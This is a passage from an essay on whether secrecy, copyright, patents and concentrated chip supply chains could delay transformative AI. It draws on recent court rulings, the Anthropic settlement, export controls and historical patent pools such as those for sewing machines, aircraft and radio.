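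A developer can also reproduce the results of a rival's secret methods without learning the methods. It does this by sending millions of questions to the rival's model and training its own model on the answers, a practice usually called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least ten million exchanges, which Epoch AI estimates could amount to 100 billion *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model processes. DeepSeek needed only about four billion tokens to transfer much of the ability of its R1 model to smaller models.

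Smaller student models are worse copies. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold disadvantage in computing severalfold but cannot remove it. A developer can also keep its best model private so that rivals can't copy it. Distillation mainly helps a company catch up, and the company still needs its own methods to surpass the model it copied.

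### Bostrom on openness and speed

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), written when most leading developers published freely, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether publishing more would speed up AI development. He argued that publication saves researchers from repeating one another's work and lets more people use each idea. But a company that can't keep its discoveries secret may earn less from them and so spend less on research. He thought a law or social norm that pushed every developer to be more open could either speed up or slow down progress.

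He was more confident about the effect of a single developer choosing to publish more than its commercial interest required. He thought progress would probably speed up modestly, because other companies' incentives would change little. Some incentives to innovate remain even under full openness. Copying takes time, so the inventor keeps a head start, and talented researchers prefer employers that let them build a reputation by publishing.

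Events since 2017 are consistent with secrecy having slowed AI progress modestly, though they don't show how large the effect was. The best models improved faster while developers became more secretive, but developers also spent far more on computing, which could have hidden a substantial slowdown from secrecy.

Bostrom also argued that secrecy favours large groups. If every developer must make all the discoveries itself, a group's chance of finishing first rises more than in proportion to its size. By the earlier calculation, a company with ten teams can search for ten missing insights at once and expects to finish in 2.9 years, while a company with one team expects to take ten years. The small company would win about one race in a hundred, compared with one in eleven if its chances were proportional to its size. Secrecy therefore delays small developers more than it delays the technology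 as a whole, because a large developer is likely to finish first even without secrecy. Bostrom's main worry about openness was its effect on the race between developers and on their willingness to pause for safety.

### AI systems that do research

AI can shorten rediscovery by searching faster and by running many searches at once, so that a company with few researchers is no longer limited to one insight at a time. In one recent case, AI reconstructed a lot from small clues. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Each fix showed where to look, and a computer can quickly check whether an attack works.

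A rediscovered training method takes longer to check, because someone has to train a model. Suppose, for illustration, that finding an insight takes a year on average, with half spent thinking and programming and half waiting for experiments. If AI made the first half ten times faster, the average would fall to 0.55 years, and finding ten insights in parallel would take 1.6 years instead of 2.9. Making the first half a thousand times faster would shorten the search for all ten by only about another month and a half. More chips would help, because a company could run more experiments at once.

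Companies also need chips to use a rediscovered method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if new algorithms work best at large scale, developers will not get the full benefit of even a sudden leap in algorithm quality until they have enough computing power.

Faster rediscovery may not bring the followers closer, because the leading developers have the best AI and the most chips to run it on. They may find new secrets faster than others recover the old ones. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), however, concludes that secrecy could slow the followers substantially, but that they would eventually catch up as long as some progress kept spreading through the whole field.

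## Training data with millions of owners, chips with a handful of suppliers

A company that had rediscovered all its rivals' secrets would still need text and chips to train its models. Almost everyone who has posted a paragraph online owns the copyright in it, so no ingredient of AI has more owners than text. The chip supply is much more concentrated, since every manufacturer of the most advanced chips depends on machines made by one Dutch company.

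### Ponton's warning

Ponton argued in 2024 that AI has an anticommons weakness because its models learn from the works of millions of rights holders. She warned that if all of them could enforce a right to exclude, it "could signal the end of AI", but she thought the law could prevent this. One of her suggestions is compulsory licensing, which lets anyone use a work by paying a fee, whether or not the owner agrees. Her most original idea comes from bankruptcy law. When thousands of people have claims against a bankrupt company, an American court can set up a trust to pay them and issue a *channeling injunction*, which sends the claimants to the trust and stops them from suing the company. Under a similar arrangement for AI, copyright owners could claim payment but couldn't block the use of their works.

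Developers' own statements support her. The astronomer P. K. G. Williams writes in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) that OpenAI stated in a legal filing that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a court in September 2026 that it had needed essentially all publicly available text to train a general-purpose model. Both companies had a reason to say this, because using works without a licence is easier to defend when licensing so many of them is hard.

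However, the millions of owners in Ponton's argument can stop AI only if courts let them forbid training on their text and developers can't find enough elsewhere.

### Three American rulings on fair use

Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025. Three authors had sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its Claude models. Alsup held that the training was fair use because the model learnt from the books to produce something new. The authors also feared that Claude would flood the market with competing books. PYMNTS reports that Alsup compared this fear to complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" creates competition.

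Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for the developer but rejected much of Alsup's reasoning. He thought training would be unlawful in many circumstances because of *market dilution*. A model trained on novels could generate so many new ones that human novelists sell fewer books, even if it never copies a sentence. The authors suing Meta had not produced enough evidence to prove this. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes Meta's victory to the plaintiffs' poor lawyering. Authors with better evidence could therefore win the same argument.

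The first American appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points in each judgment. The start-up Ross Intelligence trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos containing questions that its contractors had written using thousands of headnotes. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) held in September 2026 that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

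*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) states its conclusion in its title and was written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. But Ross's product returned passages from court judgments rather than generating text, and some law firms dropped Westlaw for it. A general chatbot is not a substitute for most of the pages it learnt from. *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (Morrison Foerster, February 2026) described a developing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which favours fair use. The firm has represented OpenAI, so it is no more neutral than the Copyright Alliance. Still, the Ross ruling seems most dangerous to developers of specialised products that compete with the works they copied.

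The cost of defending itself had forced Ross, a small company, to close in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued and more than five years before the appeal was decided.

Music publishers are now testing the same question against Anthropic. On 21 October 2026 the judge seemed open to treating training on lyrics as fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In early November a judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them amend their complaint (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

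### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, which Alsup accepted as fair use. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries and kept them as a permanent collection. Alsup ruled that this was not fair use, whatever the company later did with them. *Training on Trial* (2026) points out that Chhabria did not treat Meta's use of pirated books as decisive.

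In July 2025 Alsup let the three authors sue on behalf of everyone who owned the rights to books in two of the pirate libraries. About 482,000 works remained after the court removed duplicates and books whose copyright was not registered in time. American law allows a court to award a fixed sum for each infringed work without proof of loss. *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* (Lou, 2026) gives the range as $200 for an innocent infringement to $150,000 for a wilful one. For 482,000 books, the total would be between about $96 million and $72 billion. Anthropic had won on training, but the trial over piracy could still have ruined it.

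Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book before legal fees. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, by which time owners had claimed about 91% of the books, according to AP (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that she rejected objections that the amount was too small, and that the settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case.

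Anthropic's annualised revenue was a little over $5 billion when it agreed to the settlement in September 2025, so the payment was about 30% of a year's revenue. By February 2026 annualised revenue had reached $14 billion, and the same sum was less than six weeks' revenue. Lou notes that the company had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models.

The $3,000 was also a price for pirating a book, not for training on it. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy a second-hand copy for perhaps $20, scan it and train on it, and the author can't use copyright to stop this unless a higher court disagrees with Alsup.

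Ponton's fear looks more reasonable if courts do require permission for training. At $3,000 for a book of 100,000 words, the rate is three cents a word. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which would have cost more than $300 billion at that rate. Few owners of forum posts would demand that much, but a general right to payment could still become very expensive.

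### Half a million owners and one seller

An American class action removes the need to get each owner's consent separately. A few owners negotiate for all of them, the court checks whether the terms are fair, and the settlement binds everyone who does not opt out. Lou points out that owners don't have to do anything unless they want to collect the money, which requires filing a claim.

The settlement therefore works like the single seller in the pricing model, who asks for less in total than many separate owners would. An owner can leave the class and sue alone, but can't stop the others from settling. Most have little reason to leave, because a lawsuit over one book costs far more than the owner is likely to recover. Lou calls this reluctance to sue individually "rational apathy", and it protects a developer until somebody gathers the owners into a class.

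This cure for an anticommons works best for claims over what a developer has already done. Google tried to get permission for future use in the same way. After scanning millions of library books, it agreed a settlement with authors and publishers in 2008 that would have let it sell whole books unless their owners opted out. Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in 2011, partly because he thought a class action should not hand over future rights from people who had merely stayed silent. Anthropic's settlement contains no licence for future training.

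Lou expects the settlement to strengthen owners' position in later cases. Courts deciding on fair use consider the harm to the owner's market, and a developer can argue that no market for training licences exists. Lou thinks owners will now point to $3,000 a book as proof that one does. This argument might persuade some judges. Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the trial court in the Ross case considered a potential market for training data. But a developer can answer that Anthropic paid for downloading pirated books, and that a judge had already ruled that the training itself needed no licence.

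### Europe lets owners opt out

European Union law has no general fair-use rule, but since 2019 it has had an exception for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns. Anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the rights.

The EU's highest court has yet to decide whether this covers the training of AI models. In November 2026 one of its advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, concluded that it generally does (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The case was brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions on training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He also warned that some of his views on such hypothetical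 matters were provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The judges often follow an Advocate General but don't have to, and if they decline to answer, as he advised, the question will stay open.

Even on Szpunar's reading, owners can refuse. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains that a developer may not use obvious pirate sites or get around technical barriers, and must respect an objection that software can read. A website's operator can object through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may copy. Europe therefore gives owners a real right to block use of their work, but only if they take steps to exercise it.

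Millions of owners won't each write such a file, but a company that runs websites for them can do it for all of them at once. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites. Restrictions were already spreading quickly. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that in the year to April 2024, sites holding about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, barred AI crawlers. The share was above 28% among C4's most important and actively maintained sources. Ponton's argument requires owners to refuse simultaneously, which is easier to organise than their number suggests.

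German courts have reached mixed results. Hamburg courts held that a non-profit's image dataset fell within the mining exception. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI in Munich, where the court found that song lyrics were "reproducibly included in the models" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *World Map Copyright Cases*, 2026). If higher courts agree, a model that has memorised a work could itself count as an unlawful copy, wherever the developer trained it. Developers could respond by training their models to memorise less.

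Developers can also train where the law is more permissive. Japan and Singapore have broad copyright exceptions that do not let owners opt out as Europe does. In Britain, Getty Images dropped its main claim over the training of an image generator because it could not show that the training had happened there. In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, Biga (2026) argues that countries with strict rules mainly lose the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. The funding is a reason for caution, but the argument is plausible because a country can use copyright to push training elsewhere more easily than to prevent it.

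### Buying text, or doing without it

Developers have bought licences from owners that control a lot of material. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its discussions. Reddit's users own what they write, but its terms of service let the company license their posts, so Google negotiated with one seller instead of millions. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing. The prices might have been much higher if the developers had believed they had no legal defence for using the material without a licence.

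A developer could also use only text that nobody can withhold. In June 2025 a group of researchers released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They used it to train two seven-billion-parameter models, which performed about as well as models of the same size that Meta trained in 2023 with similar computing power. This is good evidence that a ban on unlicensed text would not end language models. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, which are trained on many times more text than the Common Pile contains.

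They could fill part of the gap with *synthetic data*, which is text written by an AI model. Microsoft used large amounts of it to train Phi-4, a small model from late 2024 that was unusually good at mathematics for its size. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models degrade if each generation learns only from the output of the one before. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this. A court that banned training on copyrighted works might also object to synthetic text from a model that had learnt from them, and no leading court has settled the question. Developers depend less on human text in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

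Copyright could still delay AI if a higher court rejected Alsup's view and ordered developers to delete existing models. Developers would then have to retrain on licensed, open and synthetic text, which might delay them by a year or two. So far, they have paid compensation over pirated books and licensed some archives without interrupting training.

### From a droplet of tin to an AI chip

Developers cannot make their own substitute for chips. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of *accelerators*, processors that do many of a neural network's calculations at once. Most steps in producing them have one dominant supplier.

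The chain begins with *lithography*, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that print with it. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and directs it with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. ASML sells a few dozen of these machines a year, for about $200 million or more each.

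| Step | Sole or leading supplier | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors for extreme ultraviolet machines | Zeiss, Germany | None |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML, Netherlands | None |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan, with about 90% | Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, South Korea | Samsung, Micron |
| Design of accelerators | Nvidia, United States | Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei |

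TSMC is a *foundry*, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. The alternatives in the last row depend on TSMC too, because it makes the accelerators for Google, AMD and Amazon.

These companies hold many patents, but their positions rest mainly on know-how and decades of work with specialised suppliers, so a newcomer would gain little by waiting for the patents to expire. Nikon and Canon, the other big makers of lithography machines, were free to build an extreme ultraviolet machine but never brought one to market.

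### Why the monopolies keep selling

A chain of monopolies, in which each firm adds a markup to the price it pays the firm before it, can raise the final price even more than the separate owners in the pricing model do. With the same straight-line demand and no production costs, one monopolist cuts use to half of what is possible, two in a row cut it to a quarter, and four cut it to a sixteenth. Use never reaches zero, because each firm earns money only if the chips reach a buyer.

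Real suppliers also have ways to avoid the worst of this. They know one another, sign long contracts and can see when a high price at one step will hurt sales at the next. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of their supplier ASML and helped pay for its research into extreme ultraviolet lithography, which gave them an interest in its success. ASML later became the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, and it supplied them to all three companies.

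Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it charges roughly four times what its products cost to make. Suppose accelerators account for half of a developer's spending on computing. If Nvidia sold them at cost, the same budget would buy 1.6 times as much computing. Training computation grows about fourfold a year, so Nvidia's margin would set the developer back about four months. This probably overstates the delay, because Nvidia spends part of the margin on designing better chips, and lower prices don't increase the supply of chips when factories are already full.

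Shortages have a similar effect. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. Buyers paid more or waited, and the largest developers, who could commit billions in advance, usually got their orders filled first.

### When a government refuses

A government that wants to deny chips to a rival gets what it wants when a sale falls through, so it resembles an owner who won't sell at any price. It can use every monopoly in the supply chain to block sales.

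The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, under American pressure. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful accelerators and of the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American software or tools, and nearly every advanced factory uses these, so TSMC can't avoid the rules by making a banned chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. In December 2024 the United States extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory.

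Companies have found gaps in the export limits. Nvidia designed the H800, a chip whose slower connections kept it just below the 2022 limits. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 of these chips. Chinese companies also rent AI chips in other countries. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

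The policy has changed direction more than once. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. Chinese officials, who want companies to buy domestic chips, discouraged some purchases. A government can keep a block like this in place for longer than any patent lasts, but it can also decide to lift it.

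### What the controls have cost Chinese developers

The effect on computing capacity is large. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in the world's known AI clusters and China about 15%. In June 2025, an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of accelerators, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. DeepSeek acknowledged in late 2025 that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because DeepSeek had trained it with less computation.

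The effect on what Chinese models can do is smaller. A country with a fifth of its rival's computing power would be about fourteen months behind if computing power kept growing fourfold a year and nothing else mattered. The actual lag has averaged about seven months since 2023, so Chinese developers seem to have made up about half of the expected gap through more efficient training, published research and distillation.

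Nobody knows how much of the remaining seven months the controls caused. American companies had a lead and more money before 2022, and Chinese developers would probably still trail somewhat even with unlimited access to chips. But models' release dates don't measure all of the damage. A developer short of chips can train one good model and still be unable to serve many customers or run many experiments, and being unable to run experiments becomes a bigger problem as AI systems do more of the research.

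Whatever their exact size, these delays have affected developers who were already behind, and the controls may even have left more chips for American developers. The controls have therefore done little to postpone transformative AI, unless a Chinese developer would otherwise have built it first. Governments could, however, use the same supply chain to limit all developers.

China is trying to build its own chip supply chain. Its largest foundry, SMIC, makes accelerators for Huawei with older lithography machines, which need more steps and produce more defective chips. In December 2025, press reports described a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in Shenzhen that could generate the light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

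## How industries get past blocking rights

China is responding to the block on chip-making machines by trying to build its own, which is one of the slowest ways to get past a block. A company facing a blocking right can usually find a faster way. The times below are rough judgements based on the cases in this section.

| Way out | Who has to act | Usual time | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-licence | Two owners | Months, or years if they are in court | One has nothing the other wants |
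| Patent pool | All the important owners | One to several years | A necessary owner stays out |
| Merger | A buyer and a willing seller | Months to two years | Competition authorities object |
| Compulsory licence | A legislature, court or regulator | Years | The user also needs secret know-how |
| Government use | A government | None | The work is purely commercial |
| Moving abroad | The developer | Months to two years | The owner has rights there too |
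| Inventing around | The developer | Months to several years | No substitute is good enough |
| Infringing now, paying later | The developer | None | A court orders it to stop |

### Four owners in Albany

By the mid-1850s, nobody could make a useful sewing machine in the United States without infringing several patents. In 1846, Elias Howe had patented a machine that locked each stitch using a shuttle and a needle with its eye near the point. Three manufacturers (Isaac Singer's company, Grover & Baker, and Wheeler & Wilson) controlled patents on other necessary parts, such as the mechanism that moves the cloth forward. Howe, who sold licences rather than machines, began suing manufacturers in 1852 and won. The manufacturers also sued one another.

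In October 1856, when most of the patent owners were in Albany, New York, for a trial, Orlando Potter, a lawyer and the president of Grover & Baker, proposed that the four owners combine their patents. The three manufacturers agreed, but Howe held out because he was doing well from his licences. They persuaded him by offering $5 for every machine sold in the United States, $1 for every machine exported, and a promise to license at least 24 manufacturers. Each member paid the pool $15 a machine, about 12% of the price of a $125 Singer. The pool cut this to $7 in 1860.

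Adam Mossoff's *A Stitch in Time* treats the sewing machine patent dispute as the first American patent thicket and as proof that such thickets can frustrate a product's commercial development. The dispute probably delayed the industry by less than the four years between Howe's first suits and the pool. Singer sold between 800 and 900 machines a year from 1853 to 1855, about 2,600 in 1856 and about 11,000 in 1859. Most of the growth came after the patent owners met and settled late in 1856, but sales had already tripled that year. Singer had also begun to let customers pay in instalments, which mattered because the average family earned less than $500 a year.

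Mossoff acknowledges that a thicket today may consist of thousands of patents with scattered owners, which makes the same solution harder to arrange than it was for four parties who could meet in one hotel.

However, the economists Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser found that the pool seemed to discourage patenting and innovation, especially among its own members, according to Written Description's *Lampe & Moser on Patent Pools* (2012). Because patent counts are an imperfect measure of invention, they also looked at how many stitches a machine could sew per minute. Speeds improved little while the pool existed and picked up again after it ended in 1877. The members paid for lawsuits out of a common fund, so an outsider with a better machine faced a stronger opponent. Many outsiders worked on the chain stitch instead, which avoided the pool's patents but unravelled more easily.

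Lampe and Moser studied twenty American industries in which companies formed patent pools in the 1930s, when the government enforced competition law weakly. Patenting fell by 16% after a pool formed, with the decline concentrated in fields where the members had competed to improve rival technologies. A pool can therefore slow later improvements even if it brings an existing product to market sooner. For transformative AI, the slowdown could matter more than the faster release, because developers have yet to invent some of what it needs.

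### Aircraft and the government's threat

Orville and Wilbur Wright received an American patent in 1906 on their method of keeping an aeroplane level in flight. They sued Glenn Curtiss, their main American rival, in 1909. An appeals court ruled for the Wrights in January 1914, but Curtiss kept selling aircraft with changed controls, and the dispute resumed. Curtiss also held patents, including some on seaplanes.

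In the usual account, these disputes left American aviation so far behind that the government had to step in. In March 1917, a month before the United States entered the First World War, Congress set aside $1 million to buy the important patents or take them by force. With war beginning and seizure a credible threat, the manufacturers formed a pool about four months later, in July. Each member paid $200 per aircraft, of which $135 went to the company that now owned the Wrights' patent and $40 to Curtiss's company, until each company had received $2 million.

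Ron Katznelson and John Howells dispute this account in *The Myth of the Early Aviation Patent Hold-up* (2015), arguing that patents were not preventing American companies from building aircraft in 1917. The owner of the Wrights' patent had recently been asking for 5% of the price of each aircraft and at least $10,000 a year from every manufacturer. The government, which was almost the only large buyer, used the threat of taking the patents to push royalties down. On this reading, the pool lowered the government's costs, but manufacturers did not need it to build aircraft.

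Purchasing figures support Katznelson and Howells. By one widely quoted tally, Germany and France each spent more than $20 million on military aircraft between 1908 and 1913, while the United States spent less than half a million. An industry with so few customers would have been small even without patents. American production jumped from about 400 aircraft in 1916 to about 14,000 in 1918, but war orders explain that at least as well as the patent pool does. Katznelson and Howells are less convincing about companies that never started because they expected the Wrights to sue, since such companies leave few records. Even if the patents held back American aviation, European designers kept improving aircraft throughout the dispute, and the United States built thousands of aircraft to a British design during the war.

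### A valve that nobody could sell

Radio is a better example of a true deadlock. The most useful component in early radio was the triode, a glass valve that could amplify a weak signal. Lee de Forest had invented it by adding a third electrode to John Ambrose Fleming's valve. The American branch of the Marconi company owned Fleming's patent, and the telephone company AT&T had bought the rights to de Forest's. In 1916 a court held that the triode infringed Fleming's patent, but Marconi had no right to use de Forest's addition, so neither company could sell triodes.

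The two companies could have exchanged licences at once, but they were rivals and did not. The US Navy broke the deadlock during the war by promising to protect its suppliers against patent claims, which let them combine every owner's best parts in one radio. The deadlock returned when the war ended and the promise lapsed.

A merger and cross-licensing then ended the dispute. In 1919 General Electric, with the Navy's encouragement, bought out American Marconi and turned it into the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). General Electric and AT&T agreed a cross-licence covering radio in July 1920, and the manufacturer Westinghouse joined the group in 1921. The dispute ended less than four years after the court ruling, and the Navy had suspended it for part of that time. AT&T had been using triodes to amplify calls on its coast-to-coast telephone line since 1915. The Supreme Court held Fleming's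 patent invalid in 1943, 21 years after it expired.

The companies had replaced a deadlock with a dominant group. The government brought a competition case against the group in 1930, and two years later General Electric and Westinghouse had to give up their shares in RCA. Regulators today are more likely to object beforehand. In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals license, but it abandoned the deal seventeen months later under pressure from competition authorities.

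AI companies can get much of what a merger offers without buying the other company, by licensing its technology and hiring its staff. Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection a reported $650 million in 2024, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its staff. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its leaders, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Unlike a patent licence alone, such a deal brings know-how as well as legal rights. It works only when the company that owns the technology is small enough to buy and willing to sell.

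### The AI industry's own pool

Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Genentech launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) on 8 April 2026, after working on it for about a year. Block, a payments company, and Figma, a design software company, also joined at the start, and eBay and TD Bank sit on the board as observers.

Each member of SAIL lets the others use its patents on foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses) and on the software that supports them, including training software. According to *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), by the law firm CMS, the licence is worldwide and royalty-free, and a member can't pass it on to anyone else. The licence doesn't cover hardware, user interfaces, applications or versions of a model built for a particular field. Members pay $25,000 a year, which covers running costs. Because members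 pay no royalties, Scherer does not count SAIL as a patent pool, but CMS does.

The pool contains fewer patents than the publicity suggests. Shared AI License Foundation (2026), the launch announcement, reports more than 33,000 patent families, but that is everything the members have filed or acquired since 2019. According to an analysis by the data company LexisNexis, cited by Scherer, about 41% of Anthropic's patents would qualify for the licence, compared with 4.3% of IBM's, 3% of Microsoft's and 1.7% of Meta's. IBM would still supply about 60% of all the qualifying patents and Microsoft about 32%, while Anthropic would supply 0.3%.

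Anthropic therefore gets a lot for its fee. IBM and Microsoft give up the chance to charge other members for these patents, but they keep at least 95% of their patents to use in negotiations or lawsuits. They also gain if the arrangement attracts patent owners they worry about more.

SAIL has yet to attract its most important potential member, Google. Without Google, the licence does not cover the main transformer patents, so members still depend on Google choosing not to sue. Scherer reported in *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (2026) that OpenAI, Nvidia, xAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were all outside SAIL when it launched, and that it was still looking for members at the end of May. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Scherer that leading companies believe their own products give them an advantage and so have less reason to support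 a shared approach. Linda Biel, who manages SAIL, said it had not ruled out Chinese members but did not want to admit a company with "a history of not respecting IP rights".

SAIL is modelled on the Open Invention Network, whose members agree not to use their patents against Linux, the open-source operating system. The network grew to thousands of members while joining was free, but its new *OIN 2.0 License Agreement* charges organisations with more than $10 million in revenue. The network also defines what members share by listing particular software packages. Foundation models have no such list and no standards body to decide which patents are essential. In *SAIL Foundation*, the patent attorney firm Marks & Clerk expects disputes over where shared patents end and private ones begin.

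A pool of this kind cannot bind a patent assertion company, because a pool is a contract and restricts only the companies that sign it. Companies sign because each wants to use the others' patents. An assertion company makes no products, so it doesn't need anyone else's patents. Joining would mean giving free licences to the richest companies it could otherwise sue. Universities that license inventions but sell no AI products have the same reason to stay out.

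The launch announcement acknowledges that some patents will reach "assertion entities". An agreement can help if it covers a patent before the transfer, because under American law existing licences generally bind a patent's buyer. Members of LOT Network, which Google and several other companies founded in 2014, automatically receive a licence to any other member's patent that passes to an assertion entity.

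Neither arrangement helps against an owner who never joined. Since helping to found SAIL, Anthropic has been sued by two such owners, one over the neural-network patents in Reuters' *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network technology* (2026) and the other over the attention patents that Law360 described. Joining SAIL would not have protected OpenAI from the suit by Many Worlds 2T that Quinn reported. SAIL removes the risk of lawsuits between companies that were not suing one another over foundation models anyway, so it has probably sped up AI very little so far. Its value is as insurance in case relations between its members get worse.

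### When the owner has no choice

Compulsory licences of the kind Ponton suggested replace the owner's consent with a payment. American law has few of them, but one suits the problem of many copyright owners. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a roll for a player piano was not a copy of the music. Congress wanted composers to be paid, but it didn't want one company to buy up all the best songs. In 1909 it gave composers a right over mechanical recordings, but once a composer had allowed one recording, anyone else could make another for two cents a copy. A similar law for AI training would let developers use copyrighted works by paying for them, without needing permission from millions of owners.

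Courts can also impose licences when they enforce competition law. In 1956 AT&T settled a case that the government had brought seven years earlier by licensing its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that other companies' follow-on inventions then rose by 17%, mostly because of young and small companies outside telecommunications. It found no such gain in telephone equipment, where AT&T still controlled the market and a licence therefore did little to help newcomers.

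Missing know-how can still be a barrier after a company gets a licence to a patent. During the First World War, the United States seized German-owned chemical patents and licensed them to American companies. In *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena estimated that American invention in the affected fields rose by about 20%. But the patents didn't explain everything a manufacturer needed to know, and after the war DuPont hired German chemists to help it make dyes. Similarly, an AI developer with a compulsory licence to a rival's patents wouldn't receive the rival's training code or the results of its failed experiments.

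Government use works faster because a government needs no prior ruling. Section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code limits a patent owner to claiming payment when an invention is used or manufactured "by or for the United States". The owner has to sue the government in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation", and the court can't increase the award to punish deliberate infringement. Congress passed the original law in 1910 and extended it to contractors in 1918, when the Navy feared that patent suits would disrupt its suppliers.

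The American government has sometimes won concessions from a patent holder just by threatening to bypass the patent. In October 2001, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, the health secretary threatened to do this with Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro. Within days, Bayer roughly halved the price it charged the government.

Suppose the Defense Department hired a frontier developer to train a model and agreed in the contract that the developer could use any patented invention. The law would protect only that work. If the developer also sold the model to the public, a patent owner could sue over those sales, though the government's use would continue. A grant or a minister's support would not be enough to bring an ordinary commercial project under the law.

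Section 1498 has a similar rule for copyright, which would affect the cost more. An owner could claim at least the minimum statutory damages, ordinarily $750 per registered work. At that rate, ten million registered books and articles would cost $7.5 billion if every owner claimed and the use was not fair use. A government willing to fund transformative AI could pay that, and the claims would take years to resolve.

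The law doesn't give the government access to a company's trade secrets, though if officials seized them under another power, the Constitution would require compensation. It also doesn't apply to foreign rights. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, lets the president put government orders for chips ahead of other customers' orders at American suppliers, but he can't compel ASML to ship a chipmaking machine from the Netherlands. An American state project could therefore overcome every domestic veto over patents and published text, but it would still depend on other countries for hardware.

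### Moving the work

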